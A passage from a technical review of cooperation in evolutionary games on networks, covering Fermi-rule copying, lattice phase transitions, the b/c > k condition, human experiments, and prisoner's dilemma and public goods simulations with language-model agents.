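| Kagome lattice | Connected across the network | 3/2 at K = 0, then falls steadily |
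| Random graph of triangles | Connected across the network | About 3/2 at K = 0, then falls steadily |

At low noise, the random graph of triangles supports cooperation at higher values of b than any of the other networks. Above a noise level of about 0.4, the random graph without triangles does best. Loops longer than a triangle reduce cooperation because they bring different branches of a cluster back together, with a defector between them. This is surprising because theorists first used lattices to show that local neighbourhoods help cooperators. Much of the benefit comes from having fixed partners, and the lattice's regular geometry removes some of it.

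From the lattice results, Szabó and colleagues conjectured that cooperation survives as K goes to zero when overlapping triangles connect the whole network, a condition physicists call triangle percolation. In further simulations, cooperators survived in this limit on the triangular lattice and on the square lattice with eight neighbours per agent, as they had on the kagome lattice. They died out on the honeycomb and cubic lattices, which have no triangles.

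Triangles alone are not enough for cooperation to survive. The network of four-agent cliques has more triangles than the kagome lattice, but each agent has only one neighbour outside its clique. A fully cooperative clique can convert an outside neighbour, but that newcomer then earns 1, while the three defectors in its own clique earn b each. None of the three is linked to the original clique, so they have no higher-earning cooperator to copy. Large cliques also hinder cooperation because everyone inside one plays everyone else, as in a well-mixed population, where defectors earn more.

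The other exception is a line of agents, each linked to its two nearest neighbours on either side. Overlapping triangles run along its whole length, but at large scales it is still one-dimensional. Cooperators and defectors do not coexist there. As b rises at a fixed temperature, the outcome jumps from all cooperators to all defectors. The conjecture therefore excludes one-dimensional lattices.

The critical b also doesn't measure how many agents cooperate below it. Wu and Holme found that at K = 0.3 and b = 1.1, the square lattice with eight neighbours had more cooperators than the kagome lattice. But at K = 0.01, cooperators died out at b of about 1.2 on the eight-neighbour lattice and about 1.5 on the kagome lattice. So which network looks better for cooperation depends on the temptation.

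Some noise can also raise the level of cooperation on the kagome lattice, even though it lowers the critical b. According to Szolnoki and colleagues, the share of cooperators is largest at some K above zero when b is below about 1.18, and near K = 0 when b is higher. Whether noise helps therefore depends on whether the aim is to keep some cooperators alive or to have as many as possible.

These results concern games between pairs. *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* found no such dependence on the network when larger groups play. In a public goods game, cooperators pay into a pot that grows by a fixed factor and is then shared equally. Agents who are not neighbours can belong to the same group, which in effect adds links between them. A result about triangles therefore doesn't carry over to AI agents that share a common resource, even if the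 network is the same.

### Two transitions as the temperature rises

On a square lattice with b = 1.05, cooperators die out when the temperature K is near 0, survive alongside defectors above a certain temperature, and die out again above a higher one. The line b = 1.05 therefore crosses the curve of the phase diagram twice, once on either side of its peak. On the kagome lattice, the same line crosses the curve only once, because cooperators already survive at K = 0.

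Szabó and colleagues found that both transitions on the square lattice belong to a class called directed percolation. The name comes from a model of liquid seeping down through porous rock, where each channel is open with a certain probability. The liquid can continue forever only if that probability is above a threshold. Otherwise it stops at some depth.

In the game, time corresponds to depth and cooperators to wet rock. A cooperator can lead a neighbour to cooperate or switch to defection. Once no cooperators remain, copying cannot bring them back. Many otherwise unrelated processes share these features, and near the threshold they all follow the same statistical laws.

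One of these laws describes how cooperation disappears as b approaches its critical value. On a two-dimensional lattice, the share of cooperators near this value is proportional to roughly the 0.58 power of b's distance from it, so halving the distance leaves two thirds of the cooperators. On the random graph without triangles, Vukov and colleagues found that the share is proportional to the distance itself, so halving the distance leaves half. A lattice population therefore keeps more of its cooperators as b nears the critical value and then loses them more abruptly, which makes its level of cooperation a weaker warning of the collapse.

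A sharp transition requires a very large population, because a small one soon becomes uniform, as Szolnoki and colleagues note. Vukov and colleagues used between 40,000 and 4 million agents, and near the threshold they averaged over as many as a million updates per agent. With a few hundred AI agents, a researcher could expect to see, at most, large differences between runs near a transition.

Exploration removes the sharp transition because it keeps reintroducing cooperation. Prompts and training can also lead language-model agents to cooperate, so cooperation at a high b does not show that the network sustains it.

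### Where pair approximation goes wrong

Simulations on this scale are slow, so theorists look for formulas. The mean-field approximation gives a critical b of 1 at every temperature. Pair approximation, the next more detailed method, tracks how often each combination of strategies occurs in two linked agents and assumes that an agent's neighbours are otherwise independent.

The approximation fails badly on the square lattice at low noise. As K goes to zero, its critical b rises towards 2, while the critical b in simulations falls to 1. The likely reason is easiest to see when cooperators are nearly extinct. Few defectors then have any cooperating neighbours, so the approximation assumes that a defector beside a cluster of cooperators has only one and earns b. A cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 2, which is more than that defector earns whenever b is below 2. But real clusters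 have corners and gaps where a defector touches two or three cooperators and earns 2b or 3b.

Tracking larger groups of agents corrects the error. On the square lattice, two-by-two blocks are enough to produce a peak that falls to 1 on both sides, but Szolnoki and colleagues write that good accuracy requires three-by-three blocks. On the kagome lattice, tracking a single triangle is enough to give good results in the prisoner's dilemma.

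Cooperation on the random graph without triangles was harder to predict analytically. Vukov and colleagues found that approximations based on groups of five and eight agents still gave the wrong result at zero temperature, and only groups of eleven showed cooperation disappearing. Correlations between distant agents therefore matter at low noise even when the graph has almost no loops to link an agent's neighbours, a structure that might seem to suit pair approximation. Analytical predictions for nearly noiseless agents need to be checked against simulations.

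### Why b/c > k does not hold for the Fermi rule

Theory is much more reliable at the other extreme, weak selection. Its best-known result on networks is that selection favours cooperation when b/c > k, where b and c are the benefit and cost in the donation game and k is the number of neighbours. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues derived this result in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), but for an update rule other than the Fermi rule.

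Under death-birth updating, a random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site, with chances proportional to fitness. Fitness is a constant plus a small contribution from the game. Without selection, a single agent's strategy takes over a population of N agents with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if this probability is above 1/N for a single cooperator and below 1/N for a single defector. The derivation of the condition b/c > k assumes that N is much larger than k. In simulations with 100 and 500 agents, the condition appeared to be necessary but not always sufficient.

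A ring of agents with two neighbours each shows why the update rule matters. Where a long block of cooperators meets a long block of defectors, the last cooperator receives b from one neighbour and loses 2c, so it earns b − 2c. The first defector receives b and loses nothing.

Under the Fermi rule, the boundary moves only when one of these two agents compares itself with the other. The defector's payoff is always 2c higher, and raising b doesn't narrow the gap because both agents receive the same benefit.

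Under death-birth updating, the two agents do not compete with each other:

- If the last cooperator dies, the next cooperator in the block competes with the first defector for the site. They earn 2b − 2c and b, so the cooperator leads by b − 2c.
- If the first defector dies, the last cooperator competes with the next defector. They earn b − 2c and 0, so the lead is again b − 2c.

Cooperators therefore tend to advance when b/c is above 2, which is the number of neighbours on a ring.

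The same reasoning applies when each agent has a larger number of neighbours, k. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculated that under weak selection, a cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than a defector has. When the two compete for an empty site, this extra neighbour is worth b to the cooperator and helping all k neighbours costs it ck, so its payoff is b − ck higher than the defector's. Under the Fermi rule, the defector also receives b from the cooperator it is compared with, which cancels the extra benefit and leaves the cooperator's payoff ck lower. With k = 4, c = 1 and b = 10, the cooperator's payoff is 6 higher under death-birth updating and 4 lower under the Fermi rule.

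Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) worked out the Fermi case in an appendix to *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*. They showed that, under weak selection, a regular graph in which each agent has k neighbours has the same effect as a change to the payoffs of a well-mixed population. For the Fermi rule, a cooperator's payoff against a defector changes by (R + S − T − P)/(k − 2), and the defector's payoff against the cooperator changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. In the donation game, the network therefore increases the cooperator's disadvantage from c to ck/(k − 2), which is 2c with four neighbours.

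In the weak prisoner's dilemma, the change is (1 − b)/(k − 2), which is negative for any b above 1, so defectors win. This explains the high-temperature end of the phase diagrams, where the critical b returns to 1 with or without triangles.

Their equation relies on pair approximation, but later work reached the same conclusion without it. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak proved in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) that pairwise comparison under weak selection never favours cooperators in the donation game if every agent has the same number of neighbours. In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues still treat this as the standard result for regular graphs, but note that cooperation can evolve under the same rule if the game changes in response to the players' behaviour.

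Public goods games have a similar result. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, found that under the Fermi rule and weak selection, cooperation requires the pot to grow by a factor greater than k + 1, the size of the group, just as it does in a well-mixed population. They explain that pairwise comparison makes an agent compete with its immediate neighbours, whereas death-birth updating makes it compete with its neighbours' neighbours.

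When agents have unequal numbers of neighbours, as in scale-free networks, the result can reverse, so that pairwise comparison can favour cooperation and death-birth updating cannot. McAvoy and colleagues analysed a network in which six central agents are linked to everyone and all the others are linked only to those six. As the number of outer agents grows, the critical b/c under pairwise comparison approaches 23. Once the outer group is large, death-birth updating cannot favour cooperation at any b/c. The average number of neighbours does not predict either result.

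Other small changes to the update rule also matter. In birth-death updating, an agent reproduces with a probability that depends on its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that weak selection never favours cooperation under this rule, whatever the starting arrangement. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, call the contrast with death-birth updating "especially troubling", because real populations do not follow a strict order of births and deaths.

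The condition for cooperation depends on whether selection takes place among agents competing for the same site or across the whole population, not only on the order of births and deaths. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* analyses a version of birth-death updating in which payoffs affect who dies instead of who reproduces, and the condition is the same as under death-birth updating.

Turn-taking can also affect whether cooperation survives. Wu and Holme compared ordinary copying with a version in which an agent imposes its strategy on a random neighbour, with the same Fermi probability. Each agent took exactly one turn per round, and cooperation survived over a narrower range of temperatures when agents imposed their strategies. If the program had drawn agents independently each time, the two versions would have been identical on a regular lattice, because every pair would have been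 equally likely in either order. Experiments with AI agents often run in rounds too.

### Applying the results to AI agents

The condition b/c > k is the wrong threshold for cooperation in simulations of Fermi-rule agents. On a regular network with four neighbours per agent and b/c = 5, weak selection favours cooperation under death-birth updating but opposes it under the Fermi rule.

The term "imitation" adds to the confusion, because Ohtsuki and colleagues also studied a different rule they call imitation updating, which favours cooperation when b/c > k + 2. This threshold does not apply to the Fermi rule either, because a Fermi agent compares itself with only one neighbour, while an agent using imitation updating weighs its fitness against that of all its neighbours at once.

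Stronger selection can allow cooperation under the Fermi rule, as it does on the square lattice near K = 0.32. Weak-selection theory assumes that chance alone arranges the strategies on the network. When payoffs matter more, cooperators with few cooperating neighbours tend to disappear, and the remaining clusters can resist invasion by defectors. The threshold for cooperation then depends on the noise level K and the pattern of links, as well as on the number of neighbours k. Agents have four neighbours on both the square and kagome lattices, but at very low noise the critical value of b is close to 1 on the square lattice and 3/2 on the kagome lattice.

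The result that applies to a population of AI agents depends on how one strategy replaces another. McAvoy and colleagues suggest that pairwise comparison suits learners who meet their neighbours only occasionally, and that death-birth updating suits staff turnover, where a newcomer copies someone nearby. A user who asks one friend about their AI assistant is closer to pairwise comparison. An operator who shuts down a random agent and replaces it with a copy of a successful neighbour is closer to death-birth updating, and in that case b/c > k could be relevant if selection is weak.

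Under weak selection on a regular network, the Fermi rule predicts that cooperation loses whether b/c is above or below k. If an experiment in this setting found that cooperation depends on whether b/c exceeds k, the result would count against the rule.

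## Whether people and language models on a network copy better-paid neighbours

Researchers tested the Fermi rule on people long before they tested it on language models. The human experiments show that copying is hard to identify because a player who copies better-paid neighbours often makes the same move as one who reacts only to how many neighbours cooperated.

### A Fermi curve fitted to students

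In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen and colleagues put 400 students into groups of 16, each on a four-by-four lattice with opposite edges joined. For 25 rounds, every student chose one action to play against all four neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid each student €0.30 per neighbour, and mutual defection paid €0.10. A student who defected against a cooperator got €0.40, and the cooperator got nothing. After each round, the students saw what their neighbours had done and earned. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten everyone moved to a random position each round.

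The fixed groups produced 5,760 decisions to keep or change an action. For each student with a neighbour who had acted differently, the researchers compared the student's payoff with that of the best-paid such neighbour. The more that neighbour had out-earned the student, the more likely the student was to switch. The best-fitting Fermi curve had a β of 1.20 ± 0.25 per euro, which makes K about €0.83. On this curve, a student switches 77% of the time if the neighbour earned €1 more and 23% of the time if the neighbour earned €1 less.

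Dividing by the €0.30 reward gives a K of about 2.8, roughly nine times the noise level at which a square lattice best supports cooperators in the weak prisoner's dilemma. The games are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but if these students were copying, they copied very noisily.

The curve also missed a large difference between cooperators and defectors. Under the Fermi rule, everyone switches half the time when payoffs are equal. When Traulsen and colleagues fitted the two groups separately, cooperators switched 53% of the time at equal payoffs and defectors only 31%.

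A bigger problem is that students often switched when no neighbour had a different strategy to copy, which pure copying would never produce. Defectors with four defecting neighbours cooperated in the next round 25% of the time, over 1,400 such cases. Cooperators with four cooperating neighbours defected 28% of the time, though there were only 45 such cases.

Cooperation began at about 70% in both treatments and then fell, and keeping the same neighbours made no significant difference. A simulation in which players either copied their best-paid neighbour or chose at random reproduced both declines. Helbing and Yu (2010), in *The Future of Social Experimenting*, commented that exploration seems to prevent neighbourhoods from supporting cooperation within the time that experiments can cover.

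### Conditional cooperation as the rival explanation

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) ran a larger experiment modelled on Nowak and May's simulations. They put 169 people on a lattice with eight neighbours each and paid 7 cents for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing otherwise. Cooperation fell from above 50% to about 20%. It was also about 20% when the same people played with new neighbours every round.

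More than 70% of actions matched what the best-paid player in the neighbourhood had just done. With only two actions to choose from, many matches would occur by chance even without copying. To estimate how many, the researchers kept each player's sequence of actions and reassigned the players to random positions a thousand times. The shuffled data contained about as many matches as the real data. In the questionnaires afterwards, nobody reported having imitated the best neighbour.

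The number of cooperating neighbours and the player's own last action together predicted whether the player cooperated. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated too. People who had just defected showed no such increase and, if anything, cooperated less when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues called this pattern *moody conditional cooperation*.

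Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the same payoffs with 625 people on a square lattice and 604 on a network with very unequal numbers of neighbours. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues later repeated the experiment with language models. On both networks, cooperation among the human players started near 60% and settled around 30%. The players could see their neighbours' payoffs, but the largest payoff gap in a player's neighbourhood did not predict that player's next action. Players again showed moody conditional cooperation, whether they had few neighbours or many.

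*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues, 2012) predicted this absence of a network effect. In its simulations, populations of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators reached the same level of cooperation with or without a network. The prediction came before the large experiment, so it is better evidence than a rule fitted afterwards.

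Still, the lack of a network effect does not rule out copying. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) fitted three rules to the 400 students' decisions and then simulated each one. The rules were copying the best-paid neighbour, the Fermi rule and moody conditional cooperation. Under both the Fermi rule with exploration and moody conditional cooperation, the level of cooperation was the same whether neighbours were fixed or shuffled.

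The reanalysis also shows that counting matches can overstate imitation. About 75% of students' actions matched those of their best-paid neighbour, but that neighbour was nearly always a defector, so almost anyone who defected appeared to be imitating. The observed match rate was only slightly higher than the rate across 10,000 random reshuffles, although the difference was statistically significant this time.

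Experiments with other kinds of game have found mixed effects of network structure. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, compared five networks of 24 people, from separate cliques to a random regular graph, and found no significant difference in average contributions. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* used a game about dividing money and found that networks where some people had more connections than others promoted fairness when people with strong fairness preferences held the best-connected positions. Neither result is much evidence about copying, because a network can also affect behaviour through other kinds of influence between neighbours.

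### An experiment in which the network mattered

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that earlier experiments had used the wrong payoffs. They had people arranged in rings play the donation game. In their first experiment, 109 students had two neighbours each and b/c was 6. Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high when the neighbours were fixed and declined when the researchers shuffled positions every round.

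A second online experiment, with 1,163 people, varied the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c and the number of neighbours k, setting each to 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation stabilised when b/c was greater than k and kept falling otherwise. In the stable groups, cooperators clustered together, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for b/c itself, although the evidence for cooperation in the final round was then borderline (P = 0.047).

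The cooperation that people sustained on a ring counts against the Fermi rule, although it looks like support for models of copying. Under weak selection on a regular network, the condition b/c > k plays no role in whether the Fermi rule favours cooperation. On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, the rule conflicts with the result at every temperature. A defector there always earns at least 2c more than a neighbouring cooperator, however large b is, so Fermi copying would make cooperation decline on average.

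Reciprocity is another possible explanation. Someone with fixed neighbours may cooperate now to keep them cooperating later, and their cooperation is worth more when the benefit b is high. Rand and colleagues reply that earlier experiments also had fixed neighbours and cooperation still fell. But most of those experiments offered a lower benefit relative to the number of neighbours, so their results do not rule out reciprocity.

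The condition b/c > k has not reliably predicted cooperation in other experiments either. For payoffs that do not fit the donation game, Rand and colleagues replace b/c with (R + T − S − P)/(T + P − R − S). This ratio is 5.67 for the payoffs Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used (R = 7, T = 10, S = P = 0). The condition was therefore not met for the 169 people with eight neighbours each. It was met for the 625 people with four, but their cooperation fell anyway. Rand and colleagues object that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once. A later experiment with nine separate groups also met the condition, with a ratio of 5 and four neighbours each, and cooperation again fell to about 30%.

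### Hiding the neighbours' payoffs

That later experiment gives the clearest evidence that people take payoffs into account. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people play 50 rounds on four-by-four lattices. Everyone saw what their neighbours did, but only 80 also saw what their neighbours earned. The other 64 could only guess which neighbours were better paid when deciding whom to copy.

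Overall cooperation and earnings looked much the same in both groups. The difference appeared in how switching related to the payoff gap. The fitted regression gives approximately these chances of changing action:

| Payoff gap in the neighbour's favour | Payoffs visible | Payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 29% | 29% |
| 10 points | 44% | 35% |
| 20 points | 60% | 41% |

With payoffs visible, the slope corresponds to a β of 0.064 per point, or a K of about 15.5 points. Mutual cooperation gave 5 points per neighbour, so K is about 3.1 times the reward, close to the 2.8 for the earlier students. In both experiments, payoffs had some influence and the noise was large. But at equal payoffs, people switched 29% of the time instead of the 50% the Fermi rule requires.

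Players in the hidden-payoffs column did not know the payoff gap, yet it predicted their switching, with a slope about two fifths of that in the other group. This is because a player's payoff depends on how many neighbours cooperated, which everyone could see. A Fermi curve fitted to these players alone would suggest that they copied better-paid neighbours, even though they had no payoffs to compare.

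Grujić and Lenaerts point out that seeing a neighbour earn more may provoke an emotional reaction instead of a deliberate decision to copy. They also treat every decision as a separate data point, although the decisions came from only nine groups whose members influenced one another, so the uncertainty is probably larger than the regression estimates. People in these games seem to respond noisily to visible payoffs, cooperate conditionally, and often switch without copying anyone. Cimini and Sánchez have proposed that learning dynamics explain this behaviour.

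### Language models in the same experiments

In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated the ring experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, telling the models to pretend to be human players. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the values of b/c and k, and on the small ring its cooperation swung up and down every other round. GPT-4 cooperated more with shuffled neighbours than with fixed ones, the opposite of what people did. On larger rings it cooperated a lot with two neighbours and less as the number of neighbours grew. The two models differed too much for either to represent language models in general, and both are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

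In the language-model version of the 1,229-person experiment, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues prompted each agent every round with its neighbours' last choices and payoffs, followed by its own. They called the actions "green" and "brown" to make the model less likely to recognise a prisoner's dilemma. They also told each agent to maximise its earnings and described its neighbours as human. They report that this description substantially affected behaviour.

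The nine open-weight models differed widely on the same lattice. Qwen3 32B cooperated most. Versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to weaken their alignment training behaved differently from the originals. If a model failed ten times to give a readable answer, the program recorded cooperation, which could have added to such differences. This never happened with Llama 4, the model the researchers chose for the main runs.

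They also ran a control in which the links changed every round while each agent kept the same number of neighbours. The table gives average cooperation, with the standard deviation across individuals in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Lattice, rewired | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Uneven network, fixed | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
| Uneven network, rewired | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

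The type of fixed network made little difference to how much the language models cooperated, as with people. Rewiring slightly reduced the models' cooperation on the lattice and increased it on the uneven network. People cooperated less after rewiring on both networks, but they always played the rewired game second, so some of that drop may come from experience.

The lattice agents differed little in how often they cooperated. Their individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. If 625 identical agents had each cooperated with a probability of 29% in every one of 51 rounds, independently of everything else, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. Varying the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words, between agents did not noticeably widen the spread. People's cooperation rates varied far more than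 chance would explain.

The agents' reactions to their neighbours also differed from people's. On the lattice, the agents' conditional cooperation curve was typically about 40 percentage points from the human curve after they had cooperated and 24 points after they had defected. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random brought the round-to-round changes closer to the human data and reduced the gap after cooperation to about 26 points. After defection, however, the curve still sloped in the opposite direction from people's.

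### Whether Fermi copying could produce the plateau

On the square lattice, the Llama 4 agents' cooperation levelled off after an early fall, although b was about 1.43, well above the limit of 1.078 for Fermi copying. This result could still be consistent with the Fermi rule if the game was too short, if exploration kept cooperation going, or if the agents copied strategies more complex than always cooperating or always defecting.

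A high temperature, K, slows the decline in cooperation, which could matter in an experiment of only about 50 rounds, but it would also slow the early fall. In a rough calculation that treats the population as well mixed, if a share x of agents cooperate, a cooperator earns 28x from its four games and a defector earns 40x, which is 12x more. If cooperation starts at 60%, as it did among people, and K is 20 points, cooperation falls to about 30% after ten rounds and about 7% after fifty. No single temperature gives both a quick halving and a lasting plateau. The lattice would change these numbers, but it could not stop the decline at this value of b.

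In the same calculation, making about 8% of decisions at random is enough to hold cooperation at 29%. The level of the plateau therefore does not rule out the Fermi rule if some choices are random.

How often agents switched is a better test. On the lattice, they repeated their last action 57.9% of the time, so about 42% of them switched each round. The Fermi rule cannot produce that much switching, whatever the temperature:

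1. An agent can switch only if the neighbour it looks at acted differently. Take a cooperator and a defector who are linked. If one would copy the other with probability p, the other would copy the first with probability 1 − p.
2. Each has four neighbours, so it looks at the other a quarter of the time. The link therefore causes, on average, a quarter of a switch per round. K has cancelled out.
3. A lattice of N agents has 2N links. If a share u of these join a cooperator to a defector, the average number of switches per round is 2N × u × 1/4, so a share u/2 of the agents switch.
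4. With 29% cooperators placed at random, u is 2 × 0.29 × 0.71, or 0.41, and about 21% of agents switch. Even if no two cooperators were neighbours, u would be only 0.58 and 29% would switch.

Adding the 8% exploration that reproduces the plateau raises switching only to about 23%. With cooperators placed at random, switching would reach 42% only if nearly three quarters of all decisions were random. Half of those random decisions would be to cooperate, which alone would bring cooperation to about 37%, well above the observed 29%.

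Two changes to the model would avoid this problem. Exploration could favour defection, but then the agents' own bias would explain most of the result and copying would explain very little. Or each agent could compare itself with the best-paid of the neighbours who acted differently, as in the curves fitted to students. Nearly every agent would then have someone to copy and the limit on switching would no longer apply, but this version needs a separate test.

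The agents switched actions about as often as they would have if each choice were independent of the last. An agent that independently cooperated with a probability of 29% each round would repeat its last action about 59% of the time. People on the lattice repeated theirs 64% of the time. Their average cooperation was nearer to half, so independent choices would have given only about 53%.

An agent may keep using one rule for responding to its neighbours, whether it learned the rule in training or the instructions prompted it. Cooperation can then persist at any b. The rewired control supports this explanation. Rewiring breaks up clusters, so cooperation that depended on them should have collapsed, but on the lattice it fell only from 29% to 24%. Copying could in principle spread such rules too, but these agents saw only their neighbours' last choices and payoffs, so they could copy an action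 but had no direct way to copy the rule behind it.

### Telling copying from conditional cooperation in the logs

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured conditional cooperation but did not fit a Fermi curve. Logs like theirs contain what is needed: every agent's action and payoff, its neighbours' actions and payoffs, and what it did next. The logs do not show which neighbour an agent looked at. Traulsen and colleagues dealt with this by always using the best-paid neighbour who had acted differently. One can also average over all the neighbours, which stays closer to the original rule:

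P(switch) = μ/2 + (1 − μ) × (1/k) × Σ 1/(1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K])

The sum covers only the neighbours who acted differently, k is the total number of neighbours, and μ is the share of decisions made at random. The researcher then finds the values of μ and K that make the observed switches most likely. Agents whose neighbours all acted as they did are especially useful for estimating μ, because copying cannot make them switch.

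For example, in the 7, 10, 0, 0 game, a cooperator with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours earns 14. If the two defectors earned 10 and 30, then at K = 10 and without exploration, the cooperator switches to defection with probability (0.40 + 0.83)/4, or about 31%.

A good fit would still not prove copying, as the players who could not see payoffs showed. Nor does a pattern of moody conditional cooperation rule it out, because the Fermi rule can produce one. The next table assumes K = 10, no exploration, and typical earnings of 20 for a defecting neighbour and 14 for a cooperating one:

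| Cooperating neighbours | Chance of cooperating after cooperating | Chance of cooperating after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0% |
| 1 | 41% | 15% |
| 2 | 68% | 18% |
| 3 | 88% | 13% |
| 4 | 100% | 7% |

When a Fermi agent has just cooperated, its chance of cooperating again rises steeply with the number of cooperating neighbours. When it has just defected, its chance of cooperating is low however many neighbours cooperate, and falls when three or more do, because the agent is then earning too much to copy them. Researchers who plotted only these two columns could easily mistake Fermi agents for moody conditional cooperators. Grujić and Lenaerts also found the two kinds of behaviour hard to tell apart.

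Separating Fermi imitation from conditional cooperation requires comparing agents with the same last action and the same number of cooperating neighbours. These agents also have equal payoffs, but their neighbours' payoffs can differ because they depend on agents two steps away. Suppose the two defecting neighbours in the example had both earned 10. A Fermi agent at K = 10 would switch 20% of the time. If both had earned 30, it would switch 42% of the time. A conditional cooperator would behave the same way in both cases, because it reacts only to what its neighbours did.

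In a regression, this means predicting an agent's next action from its last action, the number of cooperating neighbours, the interaction between the two, and the payoffs of neighbours who acted differently. The coefficient on those payoffs is the evidence for copying. Agents with different habits need separate baselines. Otherwise, if some agents always cooperate and others always defect, each agent's last action will seem to influence its next one. Standard errors should be clustered by run, since agents in the same run affect one another. A model fitted to some runs can be tested on the others, including on how often agents switch actions and how much they differ from one another.

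With language models, a researcher can take a prompt from the logs, change only the neighbours' payoffs and submit each version hundreds of times, which is impossible with people. The altered prompt remains plausible because a defector next to a cooperator on the lattice could have earned 10, 20, 30 or 40, and the agent cannot determine which. Removing the payoffs would repeat Grujić and Lenaerts's comparison with everything else held constant.

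Even a clear response to the altered payoffs could have a cause other than imitation. A high payoff is a sign that a neighbour's other neighbours cooperated, and a model might use that to predict what the neighbour will do next. One way to check is to raise the payoffs of neighbours who acted the same way as the agent. Under the Fermi rule this has no effect, because copying such a neighbour would leave the agent's action unchanged. If it changes the agent's choice as much as raising the other neighbours' payoffs does, the agent is using the payoffs for something other than Fermi copying.

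## AI populations in which strategies do spread by copying

The language-model agents on the square lattice could copy one another's actions but not their strategies. In other studies whole strategies do spread, usually because a program decides who copies whom using a formula the researchers chose. Those studies show what Fermi copying would do to a population of AI agents, but not whether it happens. Finding that out would require observing agents or users who choose for themselves whom to copy.

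### Users who copy one another's assistants

Willis and colleagues imposed the Fermi rule on their 512 simulated users, citing it as standard in evolutionary game theory. The users' assistants ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model described a strategy in words, following an instruction such as "altruistic" or "selfish", then turned the description into Python code. The code played games of 20 rounds, and its only information was how many of the other players had cooperated in earlier rounds.

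There are three games:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or pays it into a pot, which doubles and is split equally.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group gives up one unit each. Otherwise nobody receives the two units.
- In the common-pool game, players take a small or a large share of a stock that regrows. If everyone takes the large share in the first round, nothing is left for the other 19.

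One generation of the simulation runs as follows:

1. The program forms random groups, of 4 in one experiment and 64 in another, until every assistant has played four games.
2. It rescales each user's total payoff so that 0 is the lowest and 1 the highest that a single user could earn.
3. Each user looks at one other user, drawn from the whole population, and copies that user's model and instruction with the Fermi probability at β = 1.
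4. Each user's model and instruction also change at random, with a probability of 0.25% each.
5. Anyone whose model or instruction has changed draws a new strategy of the new type.

Willis and colleagues ran this 100 times for each game and group size. Each run lasted 2,000 generations, and they averaged the last 100. They then repeated the experiment with weaker and stronger selection. The table shows welfare, which is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%). The brackets show the share of users whose assistants had a collective instruction.

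| Game | Group size | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 71% (53%) | 65% (40%) | 49% (18%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 67% (26%) | 57% (18%) | 56% (24%) |
| Common pool | 4 | 83% (61%) | 91% (56%) | 94% (12%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 19% (23%) | 4% (11%) | 1% (4%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 26% (24%) | 23% (9%) | 24% (3%) |
| Common pool | 64 | 24% (36%) | 15% (19%) | 8% (6%) |

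In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over and welfare collapsed in all three games. The 23% in the collective-risk game is no better than the 4% in the public goods game, because a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores 24% in the collective-risk game. The worst result in that game is to fall one contributor short, because almost half the group then contributes for nothing.

The simulation has no network. Groups form at random and users compare themselves with anyone, so cooperators cannot cluster, and the results for square and kagome lattices do not apply.

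### Why groups of four do better

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection is the likely reason. A small group is more likely to consist entirely of collective assistants. Such groups earn more, so other users copy their members. If half the users have collective assistants, a user's three partners will all have them one time in eight. With 63 partners, this practically never happens.

However, lucky groups could not sustain cooperation if every strategy were either "always contribute" or "always keep". In randomly formed groups, contributors and free-riders have equally cooperative partners on average. A player in a group of four gets back half of each unit they contribute, so contributors would earn half a unit less per round than free-riders.

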